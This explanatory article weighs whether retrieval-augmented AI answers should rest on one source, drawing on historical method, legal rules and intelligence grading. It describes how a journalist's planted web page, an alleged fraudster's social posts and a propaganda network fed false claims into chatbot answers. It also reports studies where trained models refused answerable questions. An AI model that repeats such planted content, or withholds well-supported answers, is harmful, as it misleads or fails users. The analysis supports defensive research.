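# Should AI answers rely on a single source? Corroboration rules for retrieval-augmented models

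## How an AI answer comes to rest on one document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer from documents supplied by a search. ChatGPT's web search and Google's AI Overviews work this way. The method lets a model answer questions about events after its training, or about topics too obscure for its training to have covered. It also makes each sentence of the answer depend on whichever pages the search returns. Often only one of those pages supports a given claim, and there are several defensible views on what the model should do then.

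In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how much a single web page could influence AI answers. He recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article ranked reporters by their results in a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain put himself first, followed by some invented colleagues and some real ones who had agreed to it. This took him about 20 minutes, according to The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026). Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking as fact, though Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not.

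Germain asked the question several times and had other people ask it too. Gemini gave no source, according to dev.ua's *BBC journalist hacks ChatGPT and Gemini in 20 minutes*. The other tools linked to his article but rarely mentioned that it was the only source on the internet for its claims. Sometimes the chatbots noted that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the page saying that it was not satire, and for a while the tools seemed to take it more seriously, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026).

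The answers later changed, but at different times. On February 23, eDiscovery Today asked ChatGPT and Gemini the question. ChatGPT no longer used the page, and Gemini described it as satirical. The trick still worked on AI Overviews that night, according to The Donut. When the technology site Gizmodo ran its own check for *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, AI Overviews named no journalist. ChatGPT, when pressed for real data, traced the story to "a single misleading or humorous source", roughly the disclosure missing from the first answers. In late May, a radio host tried the question on air in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* By then, Google's answer described the claim as a deliberate hoax and cited Germain, who said the false version had lasted for weeks.

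This is weak evidence that the systems learned to spot a lone source, because Germain had told Google about the page himself, and his BBC article and the coverage of it had given every search engine other documents to find. Google's formal response was to clarify on May 15 that its spam policies cover AI answers, according to PPC Land (2026). Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reported that Google says the wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. Germain told On Point that he found somebody else using the same trick on the day of the change. Even a well-enforced spam rule does not address honest pages that are wrong.

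### From question to answer

A RAG system produces an answer in several steps, and information about how many sources support a claim can be lost at most of them. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the fullest measurements in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of four chatbots, along with logs of the searches, and ran controlled tests on the companies' models.

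The model first decides whether to search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Without a search, the answer comes from what the model learned in training, so there are no retrieved documents to count.

If it does search, the model turns the question into queries. Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". For example, a question about a weedy lawn might produce one search for herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Further rounds can follow. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may look over the initial results and then send more specific queries. Amani and colleagues found that later queries take more of their words from earlier results. This is a sensible way to narrow a search, but it can also lead back to the same source. A follow-up query about the South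 Dakota hot-dog championship would contain a phrase that Germain made up, so any page confirming it would be his or would have got it from him.

A search engine then ranks the matching pages and returns a short list. The averages below, from Amani and colleagues, describe real conversations.

| Chatbot | Queries per prompt | Pages returned per prompt | Share of returned pages that answers cite |
|---|---|---|---|
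| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% |

The model receives nothing ranked below the cut-off, so a second source that just missed the list has the same effect on the answer as one that does not exist. The engines also tend to return different sites. Ten domains supplied 21.3% of all the results in ChatGPT and 32.3% in Grok. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results in both, yet neither appeared in Claude's. These differences make Claude's success in the hot-dog test, the only one, harder to interpret. Claude may have judged Germain's page unreliable, or its search engine may not have returned the page. Gizmodo left open whether Claude was more discerning or just slower, and the published accounts do not contain enough information to decide.

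Next the system places passages from the returned pages in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it writes. Two passages can come from the same press release without anything in the prompt showing it. An editor may have cut the line crediting a news agency while shortening the story, or the line may fall outside the passage.

The model then merges the passages with its prior knowledge into continuous prose. It writes the same kind of sentence for a claim supported by one passage as for a claim supported by nine, unless its training or instructions make it mark the difference.

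Citations are added last, and they are a poor guide to how many sources support a claim. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and used a model to check each one against the pages. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. A claim with one link may therefore have the support of a dozen pages, while an answer with four links may cite only one page for each of four claims. The missing citations mostly make it harder for readers to count sources, since claims that rest on uncited pages don't seem especially error-prone. In the ChatGPT data, these claims scored 3.33 out of 5 for factuality, close to the 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation and well above the 2.84 for claims that no page supported.

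### Four situations behind one link

Suppose an AI answer says that a bakery on Marlow Street opened in 1987, with one link after the sentence. Several different situations could produce that single link.

The bakery's website may be the only document that gives the year, in which case more searching won't help. Germain's page was also the only source on its subject at first. As Gizmodo pointed out, there was virtually no public interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page was enough to dominate the subject. Because a search can't prove that no other source exists, "the only source found" is a safer phrase than "the only source".

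Or the local newspaper may have covered the opening, but the search missed the article because the query used the wrong words or the engine rarely returns that paper. A second query might find it. If the model left the year out in this case, it would be omitting a well-documented fact.

The search may also return ten pages about the bakery, of which nine review the bread and list the opening hours and only one gives the year. This case is easy to miss because the answer looks well sourced, and most of it is. Sources have to be counted for each claim, since a total for the whole answer is close to useless.

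Finally, five of the returned pages may give 1987 because they all took it from the bakery's website. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, define a copy as a report that repeats an earlier one, whether word for word, with lines removed or in new wording. Copies are common in news because newspapers reprint agency stories and press releases. Independent sources gather their information separately, so an error in one does not cause the same error in another. Corroboration is support for a claim from a second source that did not get it from the first. The five pages do not corroborate the bakery's website, so 1987 is still a lone-source claim.

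Sources can appear to agree because a claim has a single origin, even if no outlet copied another. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as an injured player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, and worked with an accomplice to take about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. In *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, Dupré (2026) reports that the man had spread the claim on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. When some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up, search engines and AI tools sometimes confirmed the story, according to court documents. He also posted screenshots of an AI Overview that called him a 49ers receiver, which made its answer look like further confirmation. Metales and colleagues use "collusion" for a related problem, in which separate outlets coordinate on a false claim without copying one another.

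Repetition may even have helped Germain's page after he had exposed it. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article naming herself as champion, but the AI tool she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. In the Scientific American interview, he attributed this to his BBC article and a few blog posts, which had by then repeated the original claim, if only to say it was untrue. This is a guess about a single case, but if he is right, the tool counted articles debunking the claim as support for it.

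### When one document is enough

For some claims, a second source adds nothing. The official text of a statute settles how the statute is worded. A legal website that reprints it is a copy, and if the two differ, the website is wrong. Similarly, a company's press release settles what the company announced. A rule requiring two independent sources could not be met for claims like these, because no independent second source can exist.

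The authority is narrow, however. A press release proves that a firm announced 500 jobs, but it is rather weak evidence that the jobs exist. Elliott (2026) describes a more extreme case in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*. Elliott, a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, had spent weeks with colleagues going through lawsuits, property records and corporate filings on a Texas businessman who seemed unable to fund a single oil refinery. Just before publication, they looked up another company he had incorporated. Its website described more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil across six hubs around the world. The company was registered, but the business described on the website was fictional, and the phone numbers matched those of a Houston baklava caterer and a Dallas-area taxi service. A model that trusted companies' own websites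 for facts about them would have repeated the false claims.

Self-interest further limits a source's authority, so a company's website can settle what the company charges but not whether it is the best. Germain mentioned a study of searches for the best product of a given kind. In about 44% of them, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

### What a model can do with the claim

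Suppose the draft answer contains the sentence "The Marlow Street bakery opened in 1987", and only the bakery's website supports it. The model has three alternatives to keeping the sentence as it is.

To *withhold* a claim is to leave it out or decline to answer, as in "I could not confirm when the bakery opened." Papers on AI call this abstention or refusal. To *hedge* a claim is to state it with less confidence, as in "The bakery probably opened in 1987." To *qualify* a claim is to state what it rests on, as in "The bakery opened in 1987, according to its own website, the only source found."

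A sentence can hedge a claim, qualify it, or do both. "Probably" expresses a degree of doubt without giving the reason for it. The qualified sentence gives the reason and lets readers decide how much to doubt the claim, since they may know that bakeries are usually right about their own age, or that this one tends to exaggerate its history.

Four positions on lone-source claims draw on these options, and they would have handled Germain's page differently:

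- On the strictest view, a model should withhold any claim that lacks corroboration, so the ranking would not have appeared in any answer.
- Another view has the model grade the source before deciding, and a little-visited personal website whose author ranks himself first would have graded badly, while an official record might pass on its own.
- A third approach is to state the claim with a label, so that users would have read about the hot-dog champion along with the news that one personal website was the only source found.
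- The remaining position changes the claim itself: the model reports that Germain's website ranks him first and cites the page, a statement that one document fully supports and that passes the usual standards for checking citations, whether or not anyone ate a hot dog.

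## The case for withholding claims that have one source

The strictest view of single-source claims is much older than AI. Langlois and Seignobos (1904) give its fullest defence in *Introduction to the Study of History*, the English translation of a manual for history students published in France in 1898. They argue that what a document states about the outside world is "never enough to establish that fact". The writer may have lied or made a mistake, and historians rarely know enough about how a document was produced to rule this out. A single document therefore gives them only probabilities. To get further, they need several independent observers who agree. Errors tend to differ from person to person, so when separate accounts match, the most likely explanation is that their authors saw the same thing and described it correctly.

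Langlois and Seignobos accept that for most of history only one statement survives about any given fact. They tell historians to treat such a statement as scientists treat an isolated observation, quoting it under the observer's name and drawing no conclusion from it. A historian may write that Thucydides states something, but not that it happened. Their rule is milder than it first sounds, because historians withhold the assertion but still tell readers about the document. A model that omitted the Marlow Street bakery's opening date entirely would be stricter than their rule requires.

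They complained that most of their colleagues did the reverse and accepted any statement that no other document contradicted. The absurd result was that historians argued less about the wars of the Medes, which only Herodotus describes, than about the French Revolution, which hundreds of people described at the time. History looked more settled where there was less evidence. Web search can have the same effect, since a query on an obscure subject, such as Germain's hot-dog contest, may return one page and nothing that disagrees with it.

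Counting documents does not satisfy the rule either, because Langlois and Seignobos count an observation once even if a hundred authors repeat it. They treat the same details in the same order as a sign of a common origin, since two people who watch an event separately never describe it in quite the same way. Two accounts that overlap on a few points are therefore better evidence than two that match throughout. Historians who can't tell whether two accounts are independent should assume that the accounts are not. Evidence Explained (2015), a website on historical sources, similarly advises researchers to trace each published assertion to its origin and judge the original.

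Even independent agreement has limits. Langlois and Seignobos point out that thousands of people swore they had seen the devil, while no contemporary of the Athenian ruler Pisistratus left a record of seeing him. They still accept that Pisistratus existed and that the devil does not, because the devil's existence would contradict the established sciences.

They also make an exception for obvious facts that a writer mentions in passing and has no reason to falsify. Historians describe the institutions of the ancient Gauls and Germans from Caesar and Tacitus alone, and errors about such things are rare enough that this is safe in practice. With a similar exception, an AI model would not have to corroborate every street address. The exception might not cover the bakery's claim about its age, because the bakery could have a commercial reason to seem older than it is.

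Teachers in China used a translation of the French manual to train academic historians until the mid-20th century, according to *Langlois et Seignobos*, a short online history of the book.

### Looser versions

Other historians were more willing to accept a claim from a single source. Ernst Bernheim published a German textbook on method in 1889, and later writers credit him, along with Langlois and Seignobos, with a seven-step procedure for comparing sources. Historians can treat an event as proven if all the sources agree, but a version supported only by a majority must still survive a critical reading of the texts. When two sources conflict, historians prefer the expert or the eyewitness. If that doesn't help, they choose the account that best fits common sense. Agreement between two independent sources makes each more reliable.

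One of the steps allows historians who can check only part of a source to trust the rest if that part is accurate. This is reasonable for a medieval chronicle when nothing better exists, but it would be dangerous for web pages. The Texas company that ProPublica's reporters looked into was registered, so part of its website would have passed the check, and the rule would have allowed a model to trust the site's claim of 850 employees too.

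The American historian Louis Gottschalk, in his textbook *Understanding History*, generally required two independent, reliable witnesses but explained when to make exceptions. Only one person can testify directly to a private motive, for example, so the historian has to look for other support, such as the writer's reputation for honesty or a good fit with known facts. Gottschalk also trusted details too incidental to be worth faking. If an inscription names the official who built a Roman road while Augustus ruled, a historian without a second source may doubt that this official built it but has less reason to doubt that the road dates from Augustus's time. Similarly, an advertisement for a brand of coffee is decent evidence that the brand exists, even if its other claims are exaggerated. Gottschalk assessed each detail of a document separately, whatever the general credibility of its author.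 A rule for AI would also have to assess claims separately, since one page can contain both a safe claim and a doubtful one.

Lawyers know the strict rule as *unus testis, nullus testis*, or "one witness, no witness". It has roots in Deuteronomy, which requires two or three witnesses, and it entered Roman law in AD 334, when Constantine ordered judges not to hear a lone witness, however distinguished. Prussia and Austria still had versions of it in the late 18th century. The rule has since declined, but Scots law still requires two independent sources of evidence for each crucial fact in a criminal case, and Dutch judges cannot convict on the statement of a single witness. Critics object that the rule makes some crimes very hard to prove, above all sexual assault, where often only the victim and the perpetrator were present. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not require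 corroboration in such cases.

The two-source rule is a newsroom custom whose best-known users are Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein, who covered Watergate for The Washington Post. They recall in *All the President's Men* (1974) that they came to leave out any allegation of probable crime unless two sources confirmed it. The rule applied only to accusations. Reporters who lacked a second source could hold the allegation and keep asking, so withholding it often only delayed publication. In the blog post *Modern Detection*, Lee, a lawyer, gives readers a version of the rule, advising them to be sceptical of a news article with one source, especially if that source is anonymous or did not see the events.

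### Why the rule might suit AI

A historian's mistake in a book reaches that book's readers, some of whom are historians who may catch it. A chatbot can repeat that mistake to everyone who asks, in private conversations that no expert sees. People can then present the answer as evidence, as the man who allegedly posed as a San Francisco 49ers player did with his screenshot of an AI Overview.

Models also have few ways to question a source, much like historians whose witnesses are dead. A reporter can phone someone and ask how they know, but a model writing an answer usually has only the text of a page, and perhaps only one passage of it.

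A lone passage also gives little sign of what might be wrong with it. Livius' *Testis unus testis nullus*, an article on ancient history, uses a Roman land law as an example. Three ancient writers report the limit that the politician Tiberius Gracchus set on landholdings. Livy gives 1,000 iugera, a Roman unit of area, while Plutarch gives 500, and Appian gives 500 with an extra allowance for sons. Historians can't be sure who was right, but they can see from the disagreement that there is a problem. If only Livy's figure had survived, they would have little reason to doubt it.

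Ancient historians also had an advantage over search engines, because few people in antiquity could publish anything, whereas anyone can now put up a web page. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, mention Germain's experiment alongside a more serious case, a Kremlin-linked network of sites that publishes millions of articles a year. Few people read them, and the intended audience seems to be machines. In a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the responses. Later researchers attributed this mainly to "data voids", questions on which little authoritative material exists. If the only material on such a question were one bad page, a model that withheld single-source claims would at least not repeat what the page said.

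A rule that simply counted pages would fail against the same network, because anyone who can publish one false page can publish two. Requiring corroboration is a defence only if the model follows Langlois and Seignobos and treats pages as copies until there is evidence that they are independent. Web pages seldom contain such evidence, so a model that applied this standard would withhold many claims.

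### How RAG systems withhold answers now

Developers already train and engineer models to decline questions, but their methods mostly try to detect when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. One document that contains it is normally enough for the model to answer.

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues show how readily a model accepts a single document. They asked small open models simple factual questions, first repeatedly without documents, to find out whether each model already knew the answer, and then with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant passages. Without passages, Qwen-2.5-7B never refused a question it could answer from memory, but with ten irrelevant passages it refused 35.5% of such questions. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it refused no questions at all, and adding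 more relevant passages did not make its answers significantly more precise.

Without special training, the model did nearly the opposite of what the strict rule requires. A single supporting passage was always enough to make it answer instead of declining. However, every supporting passage in the experiment was correct, so the experiment did not test how the model would respond to a false one.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the model to refuse. One method, R-tuning, teaches it to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. Another, in-context fine-tuning, adds passages to the training prompts. In the version below, these passages were all irrelevant, and the model learned to refuse unless it already knew the answer.

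| Training of Qwen-2.5-7B | Refused, of questions it could answer from memory (ten irrelevant passages) | Refused, of all questions (one relevant passage in ten) | Answered correctly, of all questions (one relevant passage in ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 0% | 86% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 7% | 79% |
| In-context fine-tuning | 27.0% | 23% | 64% |

The last column is the share of questions the model answered multiplied by the share of those answers that were right. In-context fine-tuning made the model better at handling failed searches, but it then refused almost a quarter of the questions when the search had found the answer. R-tuning did less damage when the answer had been found, but much more when the search failed. If training a model to notice missing evidence has side effects this large, training it to notice missing corroboration probably would too.

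Zhou and colleagues got better results by adding a separate check. It measures how uncertain the model is without the documents and how much the documents change that uncertainty. It allows a refusal only when the model appears unable to answer correctly with or without the documents. When the model with in-context fine-tuning was given ten irrelevant passages, the check raised the share of responses that were correct answers or proper refusals from 62.0% to 72.9%.

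A second way to make a model abstain needs no training. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an answer comes from the passages or from the model's prior knowledge. Software replaces the people, organisations, places and dates in the question and passages with invented ones of the same type, keeping the relations between them unchanged. It makes three such versions, has the model answer each one, and converts the answers back to the original names and dates. The system abstains unless at least 60% of these answers, meaning at least two of the three, match the model's answer to the original question.

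In one example, the question was what position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" five times out of five, which looks like confidence. After the names were changed, it gave that answer once and replied twice that it had no information, so the system withheld the answer.

On 200 unanswerable questions chosen to be hard, Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time, while six other methods abstained between 9% and 31%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two lowest scorers, at 9% and 11%, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately picked questions that those methods tended to answer. The other four still abstained far less often than Twin Worlds, at 18% to 31%. Twin Worlds rarely abstained when questions did have answers, doing so on at most 2.9% of questions in two standard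 test sets.

The method would probably still have let Germain's page through. If someone changed his name and the contest's name throughout the page, a model reading it should pick the renamed journalist every time, for a perfect score. The method checks that an answer follows from the passages, and Germain's victory did follow from his own article. To enforce corroboration, a system would have to split its draft into claims, find the passages that support each one and group those with a common origin. It would then drop any claim supported by only one group, including some true ones.

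### True claims with a single source

The main objection to the rule is that it would withhold many true claims. According to Livius, only Herodotus reports that Cyrus the Great conquered Lydia before Babylonia, and only one chronicle records that the Egyptian king Ptolemy III captured Babylon. Rejecting every such report "would be exaggerated", if only because so few ancient sources exist. The chronicle was written close to the events and belongs to a series of texts that historians can often verify, so it deserves more trust than its being the only source would suggest.

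Ancient history is an extreme case, but everyday facts can also have a single source. Only one reporter may have attended the council meeting where a town voted to close its swimming pool, and only the manufacturer's manual may explain what error code E47 on a dishwasher means. A model needs web search most for subjects like these, and the strict rule would prevent it from answering questions about many of them.

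Sometimes the event itself is the reason only one account exists. The Forward's *For Carlo Ginzburg, It’s Personal* describes "Just One Witness", an essay by the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg about a 14th-century massacre of Jews in Provence, whom people blamed for the plague. The only survivor from La Baume had left for Avignon ten days earlier, and he recorded what happened in a few lines on a Torah. A rule that discounted his testimony because there was no second witness would favour the killers who left the fewest survivors. His account could still be partly checked, and the historian Joseph Shatzmiller later worked out his name, Dayas Quinoni, by comparing the lines with a tax record.

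Einarsson and colleagues quantified the downside of declining to answer. They studied Evrópuvefur, a state-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming membership talks. They generated 287 questions and had Google's Gemini models answer each one twice, once using an archive of about 670 articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013, and once using open web search. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

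The web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time, and the archive answers only 48.5%. When the archive lacked the material, the model usually replied that it did not have enough information. Of the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both forms, web search alone answered 82 and the archive alone answered 8.

However, reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually because they found it untrustworthy. In their written comments, they mostly complained about partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports. Each objection generally came from a single reviewer, and the objections can't be fairly compared with those to the archive, whose articles reviewers could mark only as outdated. Answer quality is a more useful comparison. Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive fit to publish with minor edits,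 compared with 72% of those from the web. Factual accuracy was similar, at 89% for the archive and 85% for the web.

Einarsson and colleagues defend the model's refusals as honest. They consider "I cannot answer that from my sources" close to what a public service should offer, and they would improve coverage by expanding the archive instead of loosening the model's grounding in it. They also found that instructions are a weak substitute for control over the sources. Listing trusted sites in the prompt raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to only 21%. Telling a model to leave out uncorroborated claims might produce similarly patchy results.

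The study supports withholding in general more than it supports the two-source rule. The archive was trustworthy because editors had approved every article, and the model could answer from just one of them. If each claim had needed a second, independent article, coverage would presumably have fallen well below 48.5%, since editors have little reason to publish two articles that answer the same question. The study therefore supports choosing sources carefully at least as much as it supports requiring more than one.

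### Keeping the rule for high stakes

Defenders of the rule can concede most of these cases and keep it for claims that would do serious harm if they were false, such as an accusation against a named person or the safe dose of a drug. There is precedent for this limit, since the surviving Dutch and Scottish requirements apply to criminal cases, and Woodward and Bernstein reserved theirs for allegations of crime. An answer could then include the bakery's opening date or the dishwasher's error code with only one source.

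This rule is much more plausible, but high stakes are not always a reason to withhold a claim. When a regulator recalls a contaminated medicine, its notice may be the only source for several hours, and someone about to take the medicine needs to know immediately. Critics of corroboration in sexual assault trials similarly object that leaving a true claim unproven also does harm. So the threshold should depend on the harm from repeating a false claim compared with the harm from omitting a true one, on how much a second source would add, and on how people react when a model refuses.

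A model would also have to judge the stakes, often from a single short question. Germain's ranking was harmless, so a rule that covered only high-stakes claims would have let it into the answer. For the women who looked up whether a certain man plays for the 49ers, the answer bore on whether to trust him with their money. They had no reason to mention that in the search box, so their question would look as trivial as one about the ranking.

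## The case for grading the source before deciding

A rule that only counts sources treats a court record and an anonymous blog post as equals. People who would rather weigh sources think one page can be enough if its author has a good record and was in a position to know, and that even five pages can be too few if none of their authors was in that position. On this view, a model that finds a lone source should grade it before choosing whether to state the claim, qualify it or leave it out.

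Grading is attractive mainly because it uses evidence that the strict rule ignores, such as a source's track record. Suppose only the local newspaper reported the council's vote to close the swimming pool, and 95 of the last 100 council decisions it reported match the official minutes. Nobody has corroborated the story, but it is probably true.

For decades, intelligence services have graded a source before deciding whether to rely on it, mostly because they have little choice. An agent in a foreign ministry may be the only person who knows about a decision and is willing to report it.

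### The Admiralty Code

Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed the best-known grading system, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War. NATO members and the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) still use versions of it. An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information, which some versions call accuracy. The wording varies a little between versions, and the tables below paraphrase one that the US Army uses.

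| Letter | Source reliability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has provided valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has provided valid information in the past |
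| E | Unreliable | Not authentic, trustworthy or competent; a history of invalid information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

| Number | Information credibility | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it; logical; consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; logical; consistent with other information |
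| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtful | Unconfirmed; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; not logical; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

Officers must judge the letter, which grades the source's reliability, separately from the number, which grades the information's credibility. Otherwise they might believe an improbable story because its source has a good reputation, or trust a known liar more because his story is plausible.

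A report needs independent confirmation to get a 1, so a lone report can get a 2 at best. Even for a 2, it must fit with other information on the subject. Under NATO's wording, completely novel information that can't be compared with anything gets a 6. A page about a contest that nobody else has mentioned would therefore get a 6, however convincing it sounded.

Suppose three web pages give an opening date for the Marlow Street bakery, and planning records show that the street dates from 1985. The grades below treat each page as if it were the only search result.

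| Page | Date given | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's register of food licences | 1897 | B5 | A careful source with occasional typing errors, but the street did not exist then |
| The bakery's own website | 1987 | C2 | Accurate about prices and opening hours, with a motive to exaggerate its age; the date fits the street |
| A blog post by an unknown author | 1987 | F2 | No record to judge; the date fits the street equally well |

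Separate grades are meant for cases like this, where the most reliable source makes the least credible claim. If the same search returned both the website and the blog post, the credibility grade for 1987 would rise to 1 only if the blogger had not taken the date from the website, and there is usually no way to tell when the author is unknown.

The code only assigns grades, so a developer would still have to decide how the model should treat each one. A model might state a B2 claim plainly, name the source for a C2 claim, and leave out an F2 claim unless very little depended on it. The developer could require higher grades for a medical chatbot than for a travel guide.

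### Curveball

A notorious failure of single-source intelligence partly supports grading and partly undermines it. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. President George W. Bush later appointed a commission to investigate the error. The first chapter of its 2005 report, *Case Study*, traced the judgement largely to claims that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. Those claims came almost entirely from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made them up.

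American agencies had no direct access to Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, a Pentagon unit that handles human sources. The unit circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

The warning that the claims had only one source gradually disappeared. In December 2000 an intelligence report attributed them to "a single source" and cautioned that the agencies could not confirm production. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In September 2002 CIA director George Tenet told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed the mobile units.

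Three other informants appeared to corroborate Curveball, with one report each. *Case Study* describes what became of them:

- An asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had such facilities, then flatly contradicted this in October 2003, after the invasion.
- An informant supplied by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, was a fabricator. Defense HUMINT issued a notice to that effect in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July.
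- A fourth source described fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The published chapter gives few details about him.

The October estimate attributed its judgement to multiple sources without showing that one had supplied about 100 reports and the others only three in total. The commission noticed a similar effect in the President's Daily Brief, where repeated items on one topic looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same person.

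Other evidence confirmed details of Curveball's story without confirming its main claim. Imagery showed that buildings stood where he said they did, but a CIA officer objected that this proved only that Curveball had been there. American contractors replicated his design and found that it would work, which showed that Iraq could have built such a facility but not that it had.

Nobody properly checked the man himself. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. The analysts could judge whether his reports were consistent and technically plausible, but they relied on the unit that collected them to find out whether he had the access he claimed, what motivated him and whether a hostile service controlled him. When investigators reached Baghdad after the war, his former supervisors told them he had lost his job in 1995, the year the secret programme supposedly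 began. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers.

Those checks would have been very hard to make before the war, but other warning signs had already reached the CIA. An American who met Curveball in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service was inclined to believe much of his reporting but told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Imagery also showed a wall across the route that his mobile units supposedly took. Analysts speculated that the wall was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them.

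In effect, the analysts gave Curveball's information the number that the Admiralty Code uses for credibility, but nobody gave him the letter it uses for a source's reliability. The estimate called him "credible", apparently meaning that his reports were technically plausible, but *Case Study* notes that a lay reader would think it meant the man himself. An honest letter would probably have been F (reliability cannot be judged) at first, and something worse by 2002. "F2" would have guided policymakers much better than "high confidence". One CIA division chief heard from a German intelligence official that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other reporting. US rules now require analysts to describe their sources in finished reports.

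However, the number would have been wrong too. The analysts already believed that Iraq was hiding weapons, so a story about hidden weapons fitted what they thought they knew. Once three more informants seemed to agree, an officer applying the code could have raised the claim to a 1. The error then spread to other judgments. According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons rested on the confidence about its biological ones. A credibility grade depends on the grader's other beliefs, some of which may have come from the same bad source.

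The commission partly sided with the strict view. Even without the warning signs, it doubted that such a broad conclusion should rest almost entirely on one source whom American agencies had never been able to question. A model reading a web page usually can't question its source either.

### How well people use the code

Officers have found it hard to judge reliability and credibility separately. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise that Baker and colleagues studied in 1968. In 87% of the grades that officers assigned, the letter for reliability and the number for credibility matched in rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone accounted for 74% of grades, so it did little to help anyone choose between reports.

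Some of this matching is reasonable, because reliable sources tend to send true reports. Samet points out that when nothing else is known about a claim, the best estimate of its truth is its source's track record. If so, the two scales are least independent for single-source claims on obscure subjects, where a model has little to go on besides the source.

Training didn't solve the problem. In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared grades from officers on an intelligence course with the answers the school considered correct. The officers' letters differed from the school's about 15% of the time, and their numbers about 49% of the time. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve the results.

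Samet then tested how officers interpret grades that somebody else has assigned. He asked 37 army captains, all near the end of an intelligence course, to estimate the probability that a reported event would happen, given only the report's grade. Their average estimates for the three highest numbers were as follows.

| Information credibility | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E |
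|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirmed) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 (probably true) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 (possibly true) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Across the full scales, one step down in credibility lowered the estimate by 0.15 on average, and one step down in reliability lowered it by only 0.07. The captains trusted a confirmed report from an unreliable source about as much as a "possibly true" report from a completely reliable one. Confirmation raised the estimate most for the worst sources, adding 0.19 to a report from an E source and 0.10 to one from an A source. These figures are the captains' opinions, not measured rates of truth, but they suggest how much a false confirmation could raise trust in a bad source's report.

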